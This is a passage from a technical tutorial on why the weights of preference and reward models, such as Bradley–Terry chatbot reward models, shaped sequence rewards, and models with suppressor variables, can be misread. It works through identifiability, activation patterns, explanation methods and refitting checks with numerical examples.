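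Researchers often summarise the strength of a pair's couplings by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Rizzato and colleagues warn that this norm generally depends on the gauge. In an example with three symbols per position, the third symbol is the reference, so all its couplings are zero. Pair X has a single non-zero coupling of 1.0, and pair Y has four couplings of 0.6. The norms are 1.0 for X and 1.2 for Y, so Y ranks as the better candidate for a contact. Converting to the sum-to-zero gauge leaves every probability unchanged, but the norms become 0.67 for X and 0.40 for Y, so X ranks as the better candidate.

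A penalty can also fix a gauge without anyone noticing, because fitting yields the equivalent set of weights with the smallest penalty. In one of Rizzato and colleagues' methods, the penalty on couplings is 500 times the penalty on fields for a system of 50 positions. The couplings of each symbol therefore nearly sum to zero. They convert these couplings to a gauge with the most common symbol as reference before comparing models.

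Recoding data can have a similar effect. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*, fit models in which answers to different questions are coupled. For example, two questions with answers coded −1, 0 and 1 might have a coupling of 0.5 and fields of zero. Recoding the answers as 1, 2 and 3 keeps the coupling at 0.5 but changes both fields to −1.0, which someone could mistake for a strong tendency to disagree. Armanetti and colleagues prove that such recoding does not change the probabilities in two of their models. In a third, which also multiplies squared answers together, the choice of codes affects which probabilities the model can produce, so it is a substantive assumption.

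### Scores for different prompts

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in a Bradley–Terry model, so the weight on a feature such as the prompt's length, or whether it is about medicine, is arbitrary. The data can still identify the weight on a feature that combines prompt and response, such as headings in answers to medical questions.

If a chatbot's average reward is 2.1 on medical prompts and 3.4 on coding prompts, we can't conclude that it is better at coding. Adding 2 to every medical score would reverse the order and fit the comparisons equally well. For the same reason, a developer who discards every response scoring below 1.0 applies a stricter standard to some prompts than to others, with no basis in the comparisons. Such shifts don't change the difference between two chatbots' average rewards when both answer the same prompts.

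### Values and noise

The logistic formula assumes fixed values plus some randomness, or noise. If τ is the scale of the noise and d is the difference in features, the log-odds are

w·d / τ

Fitting the model gives w/τ. Doubling both the values and the noise doesn't change any choice probability, so the Bradley–Terry model sets τ to 1. Ratios of weights don't depend on τ because it cancels, as Train explains in the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009).

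This matters most when comparing groups. Suppose one group of annotators has fitted weights of 2 on correctness and 1 on citing sources, while another has 1 and 0.5. When two responses differ only in correctness, the first group picks the correct one 88% of the time and the second group 73%. The second group may care half as much about both features, or it may have the same values and read less carefully. Either way, correctness is worth twice as much as citing sources in both groups. If the second group's weights were 1 and 1, a difference in noise alone could not explain why the two groups' weights differ.

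People can differ greatly in how noisy their choices are. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answers, so differences in taste were not a factor. The weight on the true gap still ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people.

Allison (1999) warned sociologists about this in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, extended the warning to models with different features, even when the omitted features are unrelated to the included ones. For example, suppose that correctness adds 1 to the log-odds and tone adds or subtracts 2, each half the time. A model with both features gives correctness a weight of 1. A model without tone can fit only the correct response's overall win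 rate of 61%, the average of 95% and 27%, so the weight on correctness falls to 0.45. In ordinary linear regression, leaving out an unrelated feature would not shift the weight this way.

A better way to compare groups is to fit one shared set of weights and a single multiplier for the second group. With ten features, this takes 11 numbers instead of the 20 needed for separate weights. If separate weights don't predict held-out choices any better, there is little evidence that the groups' relative values differ. A ratio of weights is nearly meaningless when the weight in the denominator might be zero.

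A constraint can also fix the scale. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Under this rule, both groups get weights of 0.67 and 0.33, with τ equal to 0.33 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. The constraint makes the answer unique by assuming that everyone cares the same amount in total, so it can't be used to tell whether one group cares more.

### Columns of a low-rank model

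Some personalised reward models learn a few components of taste from many users, then give each user a weight on every component. If V is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each component, and w is a user's weights on the components, the user's weights on the original features are Vw. For any invertible matrix R,

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

so we can replace V by VR and w by R⁻¹w without changing any score.

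Let the first column contain only correctness, and let the second contain length and headings in equal parts. It is tempting to call them "substance" and "presentation". Now replace the second column with the sum of the two and adjust the users' weights to compensate:

| | Original weights | New weights | Resulting weights on correctness, length, headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
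| User 2 | 0.2, 0.6 | −0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 |

The first column is the same in both versions, but User 2's weight on it has changed from positive to negative. The sign depends on the choice of columns, so it isn't evidence that User 2 dislikes substance. The products in the last column of the table don't depend on R, so they are the numbers to report if the comparisons identify them.

Requiring the columns to be at right angles and ordering them by how much variation they explain usually gives a unique answer, but it doesn't make the columns meaningful. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the reward dimensions in advance. A neural reward model has the same freedom if the layer that produces its last hidden state is linear, because multiplying that layer's weights by R and the reward head's weights by the inverse of R leaves the reward unchanged.

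### Rewards for sequences of steps

When a reward model scores a sequence, such as a robot's movements or the turns of a conversation, it usually adds up a reward for each step. This creates another kind of freedom. Let s be the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. Let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Potential shaping replaces the reward r with

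r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ equal to 1, the added terms cancel along the way, leaving only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start.

Suppose an agent in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Let Φ be minus the number of steps still to go, and add the change in Φ to the reward for each step. A step towards the goal then gets −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away gets −1 − 1 = −2. Both the original and the new reward make walking straight to the goal the best plan, and both give the same difference in total reward between any two complete journeys from the same starting point, even though we might describe the original as a dislike of delay and the new one as a dislike of retreating.

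Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward only up to shaping of this kind, with Φ the same at every starting point. Such comparisons also can't determine rewards for steps that never occur. If people also compare fragments of any length, including single steps, the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. In the corridor, for example, the original reward predicts that people choose a step forward over a step back 50% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 88%.

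The proof assumes the noise level is known and uses the noise to infer the size of each difference. Without noise, people's choices reveal only how they rank the options. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a gamble that has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is better than a sure 0 if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, winning beats 0 and 0 beats losing, so noiseless comparisons of the outcomes can't show whether to gamble.

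The fragments must also vary in length. Developers usually compare fragments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no preference. In the corridor, adding 2 changes each step's reward from −1 to +1, which makes staying away from the goal forever the best plan. In Knox and colleagues' experiments with grid tasks that end at a goal, the standard method performed extremely badly unless they added a workaround.

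### What people judge when they compare sequences

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare two fragments by regret, meaning how much worse each step is than the best available one. The argument so far has assumed that people compare total rewards. But two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, and most people would surely prefer the steps towards the goal. When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than total reward did.

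In the corridor, a step forward has a regret of 0 and a step back has a regret of 2, which are the shaped rewards with the sign reversed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret and a developer assumes they judge by total reward, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage, the negative of regret. The optimal advantage equals the true reward after shaping, with Φ set to the value of playing perfectly from each situation. So if people pick the step forward 88% of the time, we can't tell from their choices whether they dislike retreating or dislike delay and judge by regret.

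The mistake does little harm when the agent is trained in the same environment, because the true optimal advantage and the true reward have the same best actions. An estimate of the advantage can go wrong if the best action in some situation scores above or below 0. For example, if the estimated rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent could collect more reward by circling forever than by finishing.

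The mistake matters a great deal for interpreting the weights. Knox and colleagues apply their argument to multi-turn chatbot conversations. On this view, a reply's score already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. A positive weight on clarifying questions might mean that they lead to better answers later, even if people find them tiresome.

The interpretation also affects which actions the reward favours in new conditions. Suppose we recorded the shaped reward in the corridor by button, with 0 for "left", which moves towards the goal, and −2 for "right". If someone swaps the buttons, this reward still favours "left", which now leads away from the goal, while the original reward of −1 per step still favours reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data depend on the reward only through the long-run value of each action, the learned reward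 may be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the same actions.

### Reward, attention and default choices

Even for single responses, there may be more than one reason for an even split. Two answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that most annotators miss. Xing models both possibilities by writing the log-odds of choosing A over B as

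η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the response on the left or the familiar format. The attention and the default can differ from pair to pair.

If people pick A 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2. Any of these explanations would fit:

| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
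| A is slightly better | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but has a favoured format | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing proves that the same problem affects whole datasets. For any list of rewards and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. A larger network or more votes wouldn't help, because the choices identify only the sum η + βΔ. If we rule out defaults, the majority in each pair favours the better response, but the size of the difference remains unknown.

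Ruling out defaults doesn't guarantee that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses correctly. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but people pay much more attention when comparing B with C. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, and each pair is compared 1,000 times. A wins 525 times against each of the others, for a total of 1,050. B wins 475 times against A and 622 times against C, for a total of 1,097. Fitting matches each response's expected number of wins to the observed number, so when every pair is compared equally often, a response with more wins gets a higher score. The model therefore ranks B first, although A wins a majority of its comparisons with both B and C.

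A simple test can detect this example. If each response had a single score, the log-odds of A over C would equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here, 0.1 is far from 0.6. Xing ran a version of the test on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The share of variation that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. The misfit could also come from pooling different prompts and voters, so the result doesn't establish that attention was the cause.

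Passing the test wouldn't prove that the scores measure quality. If people add a fixed bonus for familiar formatting, the log-odds can still be perfectly consistent, and the fitted scores will include the bonus.

### Data that restore identification

The impossibility result allows a separate default for every pair, but a developer can often design the comparisons to rule some defaults out. If a default depends only on which response comes first, showing each pair in both orders separates it from the rest. Suppose people pick A 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.62 and −0.20. Their average, 0.21, is the preference for A, and half their difference, 0.41, is the advantage of coming first. This preference is still a product of attention and reward.

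Anchors, which are ratings of single responses against a fixed standard, can determine the zero point and scale of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that estimate an average reward and a noise level for each response. Comparisons alone don't determine these estimates, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward and noise level by the same positive number, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so the constant and multiplier can vary by prompt.

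Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are fixed at 0 and 1, the chances of passing them give two equations, which can be solved for the average reward and the noise level. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 31% chance of passing the higher one. On a normal curve, its average reward is then 1.0 noise units above 0 and 0.5 noise units below 1. The distance from 0 to 1 is therefore 1.5 noise units, so the noise level is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the average reward is also 0.67.

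Anchored rewards are comparable across prompts only if the standard behind them is the same for every prompt. Fang and colleagues obtained some of their labels by applying cutoffs to another reward model's scores. If that model learned only from comparisons, its scores include an arbitrary amount that can differ from prompt to prompt, and this carries over into the labels. Labels are more reliable when people or AI judges rate every response against a written standard.

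Information about the strength of preferences also helps fix the scores. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume that faster choices generally reflect stronger preferences. Because some annotators are faster than others, the method ranks response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. If someone picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, the model learns a larger score gap between A and B than between C and D. Under suitable assumptions, enough of these rankings identify the scores up to a shift and a change of scale. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using only 61–83% as much data. But it still compares differences between responses, so if each pair shares a prompt, it can't fix the arbitrary amount that can be added to all of a prompt's scores.

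Response times contain information that choices lack. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing calculated that a response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for a choice. Xing recommends collecting response times to distinguish close calls from large differences that people fail to resolve. This may work when annotators sense a difference and struggle with it. If annotators don't notice an error, however, they may answer as slowly as they would for a true tie, and only someone who checks the response more carefully can tell the two apart.

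## Reading weights when features are correlated

When features rise and fall together, as length and headings often do in chatbot responses, few cases separate their effects. Their weights can then be very imprecise, even if the data determine every weight in the model. More data help with this, but not with a related problem, in which a feature unrelated to the outcome gets a large weight because it corrects an error in another feature.

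### Two measures of length

Suppose that a developer adds a second measure of length to the small reward model: hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If every response had exactly 1.3 tokens per word, the data would fix only one combination of the two weights:

w(words) + 1.3 × w(tokens) = 0.3

Weights of 0.3 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do weights of −1.0 and 1.0. Someone might read the second pair as a dislike of words and a liking for tokens.

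A light penalty selects one of these solutions. Ridge divides the effect, with a weight of 0.11 on words and 0.14 on tokens. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, gives 0 to words and 0.23 to tokens. It selects tokens only because a response has more tokens than words, so a smaller weight produces the same effect. Developers usually rescale features to have the same variance before fitting. Ridge then splits the effect equally, but the lasso penalty is the same for every split without a negative weight, so the result depends on the fitting routine.

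Duplicating a feature can make it look unimportant. If a developer enters length in ten equivalent ways, ridge gives each copy a tenth of the weight. This split also cuts the total penalty to a tenth, so the model may rely on length slightly more than it would with one copy.

Real token counts aren't an exact multiple of word counts, so the data determine both weights, but imprecisely. Suppose a linear model predicts 1,600 ratings from the two measures, each rescaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99, true weights of 0.15 each, and a noise variance of 4. Each estimated weight has a standard error of 0.35 and comes out negative about a third of the time. Their sum, whose true value is 0.30, has a standard error of only 0.05, because when one estimate is too high, the other is too low by almost the same amount.

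For two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. Here the factor is 50, so it would take about 80,000 ratings to estimate each weight as precisely as the sum of the two. Much the same is true of logistic regression. Reporting the combined effect of the two measures is usually better than collecting those ratings.

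When features are near-copies, such as word count and token count, the lasso tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better. A zero weight on word count is then no evidence that it matters less than token count. The elastic net mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, and *Regularization in Practice*, a set of course slides on housing data, describes it as a blend of selection and grouping. It is more likely to keep or drop near-copies together, but how it divides the weight between them still depends on the penalty.

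### Reading expected counts instead

In *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, Liang, Jordan and Klein (2018) chose not to read their model's raw weights because, they explained, the weights interact in complex ways that examining them individually does not reveal. Their system answered questions about US geography by turning each question into a database query. A log-linear model chose between candidate queries, using features such as whether the word "peak" in the question had produced "mountain" in the query.

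They instead computed each feature's expected count across the training questions under the trained model, then divided it by the total for a group of competing features, such as all the possible meanings of "peak". The model gave that word the meaning "mountain" 92% of the time and "place" 8% of the time. It almost always interpreted "sparse" as referring to elevation and almost never to density, a mistake that is easy to spot from these proportions.

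Liang and colleagues point out that two identical features would share the weight between them but have the same expected count. The expected count depends only on the model's probabilities, so it stays the same however the weight is divided.

We would learn much less from expected counts about the small reward model, because fitting it without a penalty makes those counts equal the totals in the data. Liang and colleagues trained on questions and answers without the correct queries, so their expected counts provided information that the data didn't already contain.

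### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that half of all responses are good (y = +1) and half are bad (y = −1), and a model has to tell which is which from two features. The first is a grader's rating, which depends on the quality of the response, the grader's leniency d, and other errors e. The second is the leniency itself, which someone has measured separately:

- x₁ = y + d + e
- x₂ = d

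Here d and e are independent of each other and of y, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Lenient graders see good and bad responses equally often, so x₂ alone can't predict quality better than chance.

Subtracting leniency from the rating leaves x₁ − x₂ = y + e. This difference follows a normal curve with variance 1, centred on +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones. The log-odds of a good response are the difference between the logarithms of the two curves:

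−½(x₁ − x₂ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1)² = 2x₁ − 2x₂

With enough data, logistic regression would therefore give the rating (x₁) a weight of 2 and leniency (x₂) a weight of −2. The model classifies 84% of responses correctly. If we drop leniency, the variance of the noise in the rating rises from 1 to 2, the weight on the rating falls to 1, and accuracy falls to 76%.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. It would be wrong to conclude from the sizes of the weights that leniency matters as much as the rating, or from the negative weight on leniency that lenient graders tend to get bad responses. More data would only make the estimate of −2 more precise, and a penalty tuned for accuracy would keep x₂ in the model because it improves predictions.

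Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker might indicate a disease perfectly once we adjust for its normal level, which differs between men and women. A model can then diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A clinician who sees a large weight on sex could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

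### Forward and backward models

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) brought this problem to brain researchers' attention in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They contrasted two users of brain recordings. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs to decode the patient's mental state accurately. A surgeon needs to know which parts of the brain are involved in a function, and could cut in the wrong place by trusting a decoder's weights.

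A decoder is a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the signal that helped produce them. A forward model goes in the other direction and expresses each measurement as a multiple of the signal plus noise:

- Backward: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- Forward: x₁ = a₁ × score + noise, and x₂ = a₂ × score + noise

The numbers a₁ and a₂ form the activation pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model in which the noise is uncorrelated with the score. Its pattern is the covariance matrix of the features times the weights, divided by the variance of the score. The division doesn't change the proportions, so people often skip it.

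In the grading example, x₁ has a variance of 3, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives

- for x₁: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4
- for x₂: 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0

The pattern is therefore proportional to (1, 0). Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's score. The rating tends to be higher when the score is higher, but leniency doesn't vary with the score because the model has removed leniency from it. If the features were uncorrelated, each entry would be the feature's weight times its variance, and the signs of the weights and the pattern would always match.

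A suppressor's weight can be positive and large. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the suppressor has a correlation of only 0.04, but the best classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight, with the same sign. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

They also simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, while a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regressions and compared the weights and patterns with the true map of the signal:

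| Penalty | Correlation of weights with true map | Correlation of pattern with true map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Lasso | 0.65 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Ridge | 0.76 | 0.96–0.99 |

All three fits put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across the datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The penalties brought the weights closer to the true map, but Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on penalties for interpretation, because a model with few non-zero weights may extract a signal present in many channels, and a model with many may extract a signal present in only one.

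The simplest alternative, the covariance between each channel and the true class, recovered the map about as well as the patterns did, without any model. Someone who only wants to know which features are related to the outcome may not need to interpret the model.

Patterns also solve the problem of duplicate features. However a weight is divided between words and tokens, the scores stay the same, so the pattern does too. In a Bradley–Terry model, the covariances should be computed from the differences between paired responses, since the fit uses only those differences.

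However, a pattern can mislead if the model's score is inaccurate. If a model in the grading example ignored leniency, with weights of (1, 0), its pattern would be (3, 1). Leniency would get a positive entry, although it is unrelated to quality, because the leniency left in the rating would also be in the score. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend considering how accurately a model predicts before interpreting its pattern. They add that patterns can't separate two brain processes that tend to be active together. Similarly, if longer responses usually have headings, a model that rewards only length will have a pattern that includes headings.

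### Explanation methods and suppressors

Many tools for explaining complicated models report an importance for each feature. Wilming and colleagues tested whether these tools ignore suppressors. They proposed as a minimum standard that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. They trained logistic regressions on 64-pixel images, with the signal and distractor placed as in Haufe and colleagues' simulation. Any importance assigned to the right half of an image was an error by this standard.

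Each method's score measures how reliably it ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, three methods scored only about 0.6. Two of them shuffle one feature at a time and record how much worse the model predicts. The third, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near one case. The activation pattern and three related methods scored close to 1. The shuffling methods gave the lower left corner, which contained only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contained only distractor.

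*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what each method does in a case with two features. The grading example is one instance of that case. Shuffling leniency cuts the model's accuracy from 84% to 72%, so leniency appears important. A model trained without leniency gets 76%. The original model does worse than that on shuffled data because it subtracts some other grader's leniency, which adds noise.

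A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would reverse a decision, also involves the suppressor. For a response with a rating of 2 and a leniency of 0, the nearest point at which the model is undecided has a rating of 1 and a leniency of 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real outcome. In this example, a higher measured leniency for the grader wouldn't make the response worse.

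The methods that gave the suppressor zero importance all used the correlations in the data. One of them averages the model's score over all cases with the same value of a feature. At any level of leniency, half the responses are good and half are bad, so the average score is always 0. Methods that use only the model, or that vary one feature as if it were independent of the others, can't detect that this average stays the same.

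These formulas cover a linear problem in which one feature has no relation to the outcome. Real suppressors often have some relation to the outcome, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it isn't clear what their correct importance would be in that case.

### Patterns for non-linear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended activation patterns to models in which a feature's effect depends on the values of other features. Their method, PatternLocal, explains one case at a time:

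1. Fit a linear model that approximates the original model near the case, as LIME does.
2. Take the training data and give more weight to examples that are close to the case.
3. Compute the covariance between each feature and the linear model's score over those weighted examples, and divide by the variance of the score.

One example has two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a class that depends on whether they have the same sign. The observed features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, its best linear approximation has weights proportional to 2, 1 and −1. If d, s₁ and s₂ all have a variance of 1, the covariances of x₃ with the three features are 1, −1 and 1. The pattern entry for x₃ is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because x₃ contains neither signal.

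That calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method uses only a neighbourhood of the case. Weighting examples by closeness weakens the correlations between features, and in a very small neighbourhood the pattern is nearly proportional to the linear model's weights again. For example, if the weights on examples follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the case, the pattern's entries become 0.92, 0.58 and −0.17. The suppressor's entry is still not zero, though it is much smaller relative to the first feature's than before. The neighbourhood has to be small enough for a linear approximation to work and large enough to preserve the correlations that reveal a suppressor.

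Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they had placed shapes, so they knew which pixels carried the signal. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, two simple edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method using validation images with known answers, which users don't have for a real model. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they report physiologically plausible explanations on brain recordings of people imagining movements, but checking for plausibility is a weaker test than comparing with a known answer.

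PatternLocal needs enough representative examples near each case, and each feature has to mean the same thing in every example. It therefore suits brain scans taken from a standard angle better than raw text, where the tenth word of one response has little in common with the tenth word of another.

### What the weight gets right

Still, a weight of −2 faithfully explains how the model works, because the model does subtract twice the leniency. The weight also describes the data correctly, since among responses with the same rating, those from lenient graders are less likely to be good.

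Suppose a grader with a leniency of 1.5 gives a response a rating of 1.5. The model gives the response a 50% chance of being good. If a software fault recorded the leniency as 0, that chance would rise to 95%. An engineer who relied on the activation pattern, which has a zero for leniency, would have no reason to check the recorded leniency for the fault.

Each of these measures of the same model is correct:

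| | Rating | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model with both features | 2 | −2 |
| Weight in a model with that feature alone | 1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature | 34 points | 12 points |

The weights and the shuffling test show which features the model uses. The pattern shows which features vary with the model's score, and the weight in a one-feature model shows whether that feature predicts the outcome by itself. Wilming and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the outcome. They use "important" to mean related to the outcome because they think people assume that meaning when given an explanation. Their concern about readers is reasonable, but a method that fails their test may still describe the model correctly.

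The success of the edge detectors supports the same point. An edge detector doesn't use the model, so it can't explain what the model does. It can score well on these tests only because they measure whether a method finds the signal in the image.

This distinction matters in practice when a model uses a sensitive attribute. A non-zero weight on sex shows that the model uses sex, which may be all a regulator needs to know. It doesn't show that the model treats one sex as higher risk overall. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes, the model may be using sex only to remove related variation from other, informative features. To find out, we could compare the model's average scores for men and women.

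### Refitting the model

Anyone who plans to interpret a weight should refit the model in several ways and check whether the interpretation still holds. This requires no special tools, and a log-linear model with named features usually takes seconds to fit.

- **Sample.** Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, and refit. Drawing whole prompts keeps related comparisons together. A hundred repetitions show how often each weight changes sign.
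- **Seed.** With fixed features and a ridge penalty there is only one best set of weights, so different starting points should give the same answer. If they don't, the fitting routine probably stopped too early.
- **Penalty.** Try every penalty strength that predicts held-out choices about equally well. A feature that ranks first under one of these penalties and fifth under another has no dependable rank.
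- **Feature set.** Remove each feature, or each group of similar features, and see how the other weights move.

An analyst can compare the signs and ranks of the weights across refits, with the features scaled to equal variance so that the ranks are meaningful. The next step is to compare the predictions case by case, since two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

Suppose that three refits of the model that predicts ratings from words and tokens gave these results:

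| Refit | Words | Tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Both weights change sign between the first two refits, but the predicted ratings typically differ by only about 0.09 points, compared with noise of 2 points. We can report that longer responses get higher predicted ratings, but not that words or tokens are responsible.

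Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, ran this kind of check in the housing experiment mentioned earlier by fitting a lasso to each of ten parts of a survey. The lasso kept different features in different parts because features such as floor area and the number of rooms can stand in for each other. Small differences between samples then determine which of them it keeps, so a feature missing from one fit may well appear in the next.

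Suppressors can pass most of these tests. In the grading example, large resamples would always give leniency a weight near −2, just as the weights on the wrong corner were stable in Haufe and colleagues' simulation. Changing the feature set is more revealing. Removing leniency halves the weight on the rating and lowers accuracy by 8 points, yet leniency gets a weight of 0 when it is the only feature. A large weight on a feature that predicts nothing by itself strongly suggests a suppressor, though a correlated feature can also hide the feature's own effect. For example, if correct answers tend to be long and people like correctness but dislike length, length may show no overall relation to their choices.

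### Models that fit equally well

Refitting finds some of the models that predict about as well as the best one. Breiman described how large this set can be in his 2001 paper on the two cultures. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting models may fit almost as well as the best one but lead to different conclusions about which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

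Fisher, Rudin and Dominici turned this into a way of measuring importance. They define a model's reliance on a feature as how much its error grows when that feature is shuffled, which is one of the measures Wilming and colleagues tested. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. If the lowest value is high, every good model of that type relies on the feature, but if it is near zero, at least one good model barely relies on it.

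The same idea works for weights. In a linear model with two features of variance 1 and correlation ρ, let ε be the extra squared error that we are willing to accept. Each weight can then move up or down from its best value by as much as

√(ε / (1 − ρ²))

In the model with words and tokens, the best squared error is 4 and the best weights are 0.15 each. If we accept an error 1% higher, ε is 0.04 and each weight can lie between −1.27 and 1.57, but their sum must stay between 0.10 and 0.50. Every model within this error therefore predicts higher ratings for longer responses, though the weight on words is positive in some of these models and negative in others.

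This range depends on how much error we choose to accept, so it would stay the same with a million ratings, whereas a confidence interval shrinks as the dataset grows. The range is more relevant when a developer could have deployed any of these models and wants to know whether an explanation applies to all of them.

In the grading example, the weight on leniency, the suppressor, can vary only within a narrow range. A linear model within one percentage point of the best accuracy must give leniency a negative weight 0.70 to 1.30 times as large as its weight on the rating. We can therefore be confident that accurate linear prediction requires subtracting leniency, even though lenient graders see no more bad responses than strict ones do.

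## Explaining a single score by adding up contributions

Even when a weight is a poor guide to what people value, it can still describe exactly how the model scored one response. In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its features, calls this property completeness. Methods for explaining more complicated models often disagree. The survey cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

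Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see. One is the starting point for the comparison, and another is the path from there to the case being explained. The path doesn't matter for a linear score such as the small reward model's, where another 100 words always adds 0.3. But we still have to choose what to compare a response with and, if the features are correlated, what to assume about the features we haven't looked at yet.

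### Choosing a baseline

Suppose someone asks why response B, the wrong answer with 500 words and headings, scored 2.0. In the developer's data, 70% of responses are correct, 30% have headings, and the average length is 400 words. Here are B's contributions from three baselines:

| B compared with | Correct | Length | Headings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every feature | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
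| The average response | −0.84 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.19 |
| Response A | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

With zero as the baseline, length contributes most and correctness contributes nothing. Against the average response, correctness contributes most, and headings contribute slightly more than length. Against A, length contributes more than headings. The arithmetic is exact in every row, so we can't call any one of these rankings the model's real reasons without saying what B is compared with.

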